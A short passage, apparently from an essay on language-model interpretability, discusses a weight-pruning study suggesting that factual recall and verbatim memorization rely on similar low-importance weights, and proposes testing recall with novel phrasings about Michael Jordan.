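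This fits the evidence on factual recall better than a choice between stored facts and heuristics does. But one of the studies they cite makes it harder to place facts a tier above memorization. Researchers measured how much small changes to different weights increased a model's errors across many inputs. Removing the weights that mattered least by this measure suppressed both word-for-word recitation of training text and answers to factual questions asked without a source. Logical reasoning and answers based on a supplied text largely survived.

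A fact about one person helps with few inputs, so the weights behind it look unimportant on average. This average therefore can't distinguish a model that has connected Michael Jordan with basketball from one that has memorized sentences about him. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask about Jordan in ways that don't appear in the training text and check whether the same weights still matter.
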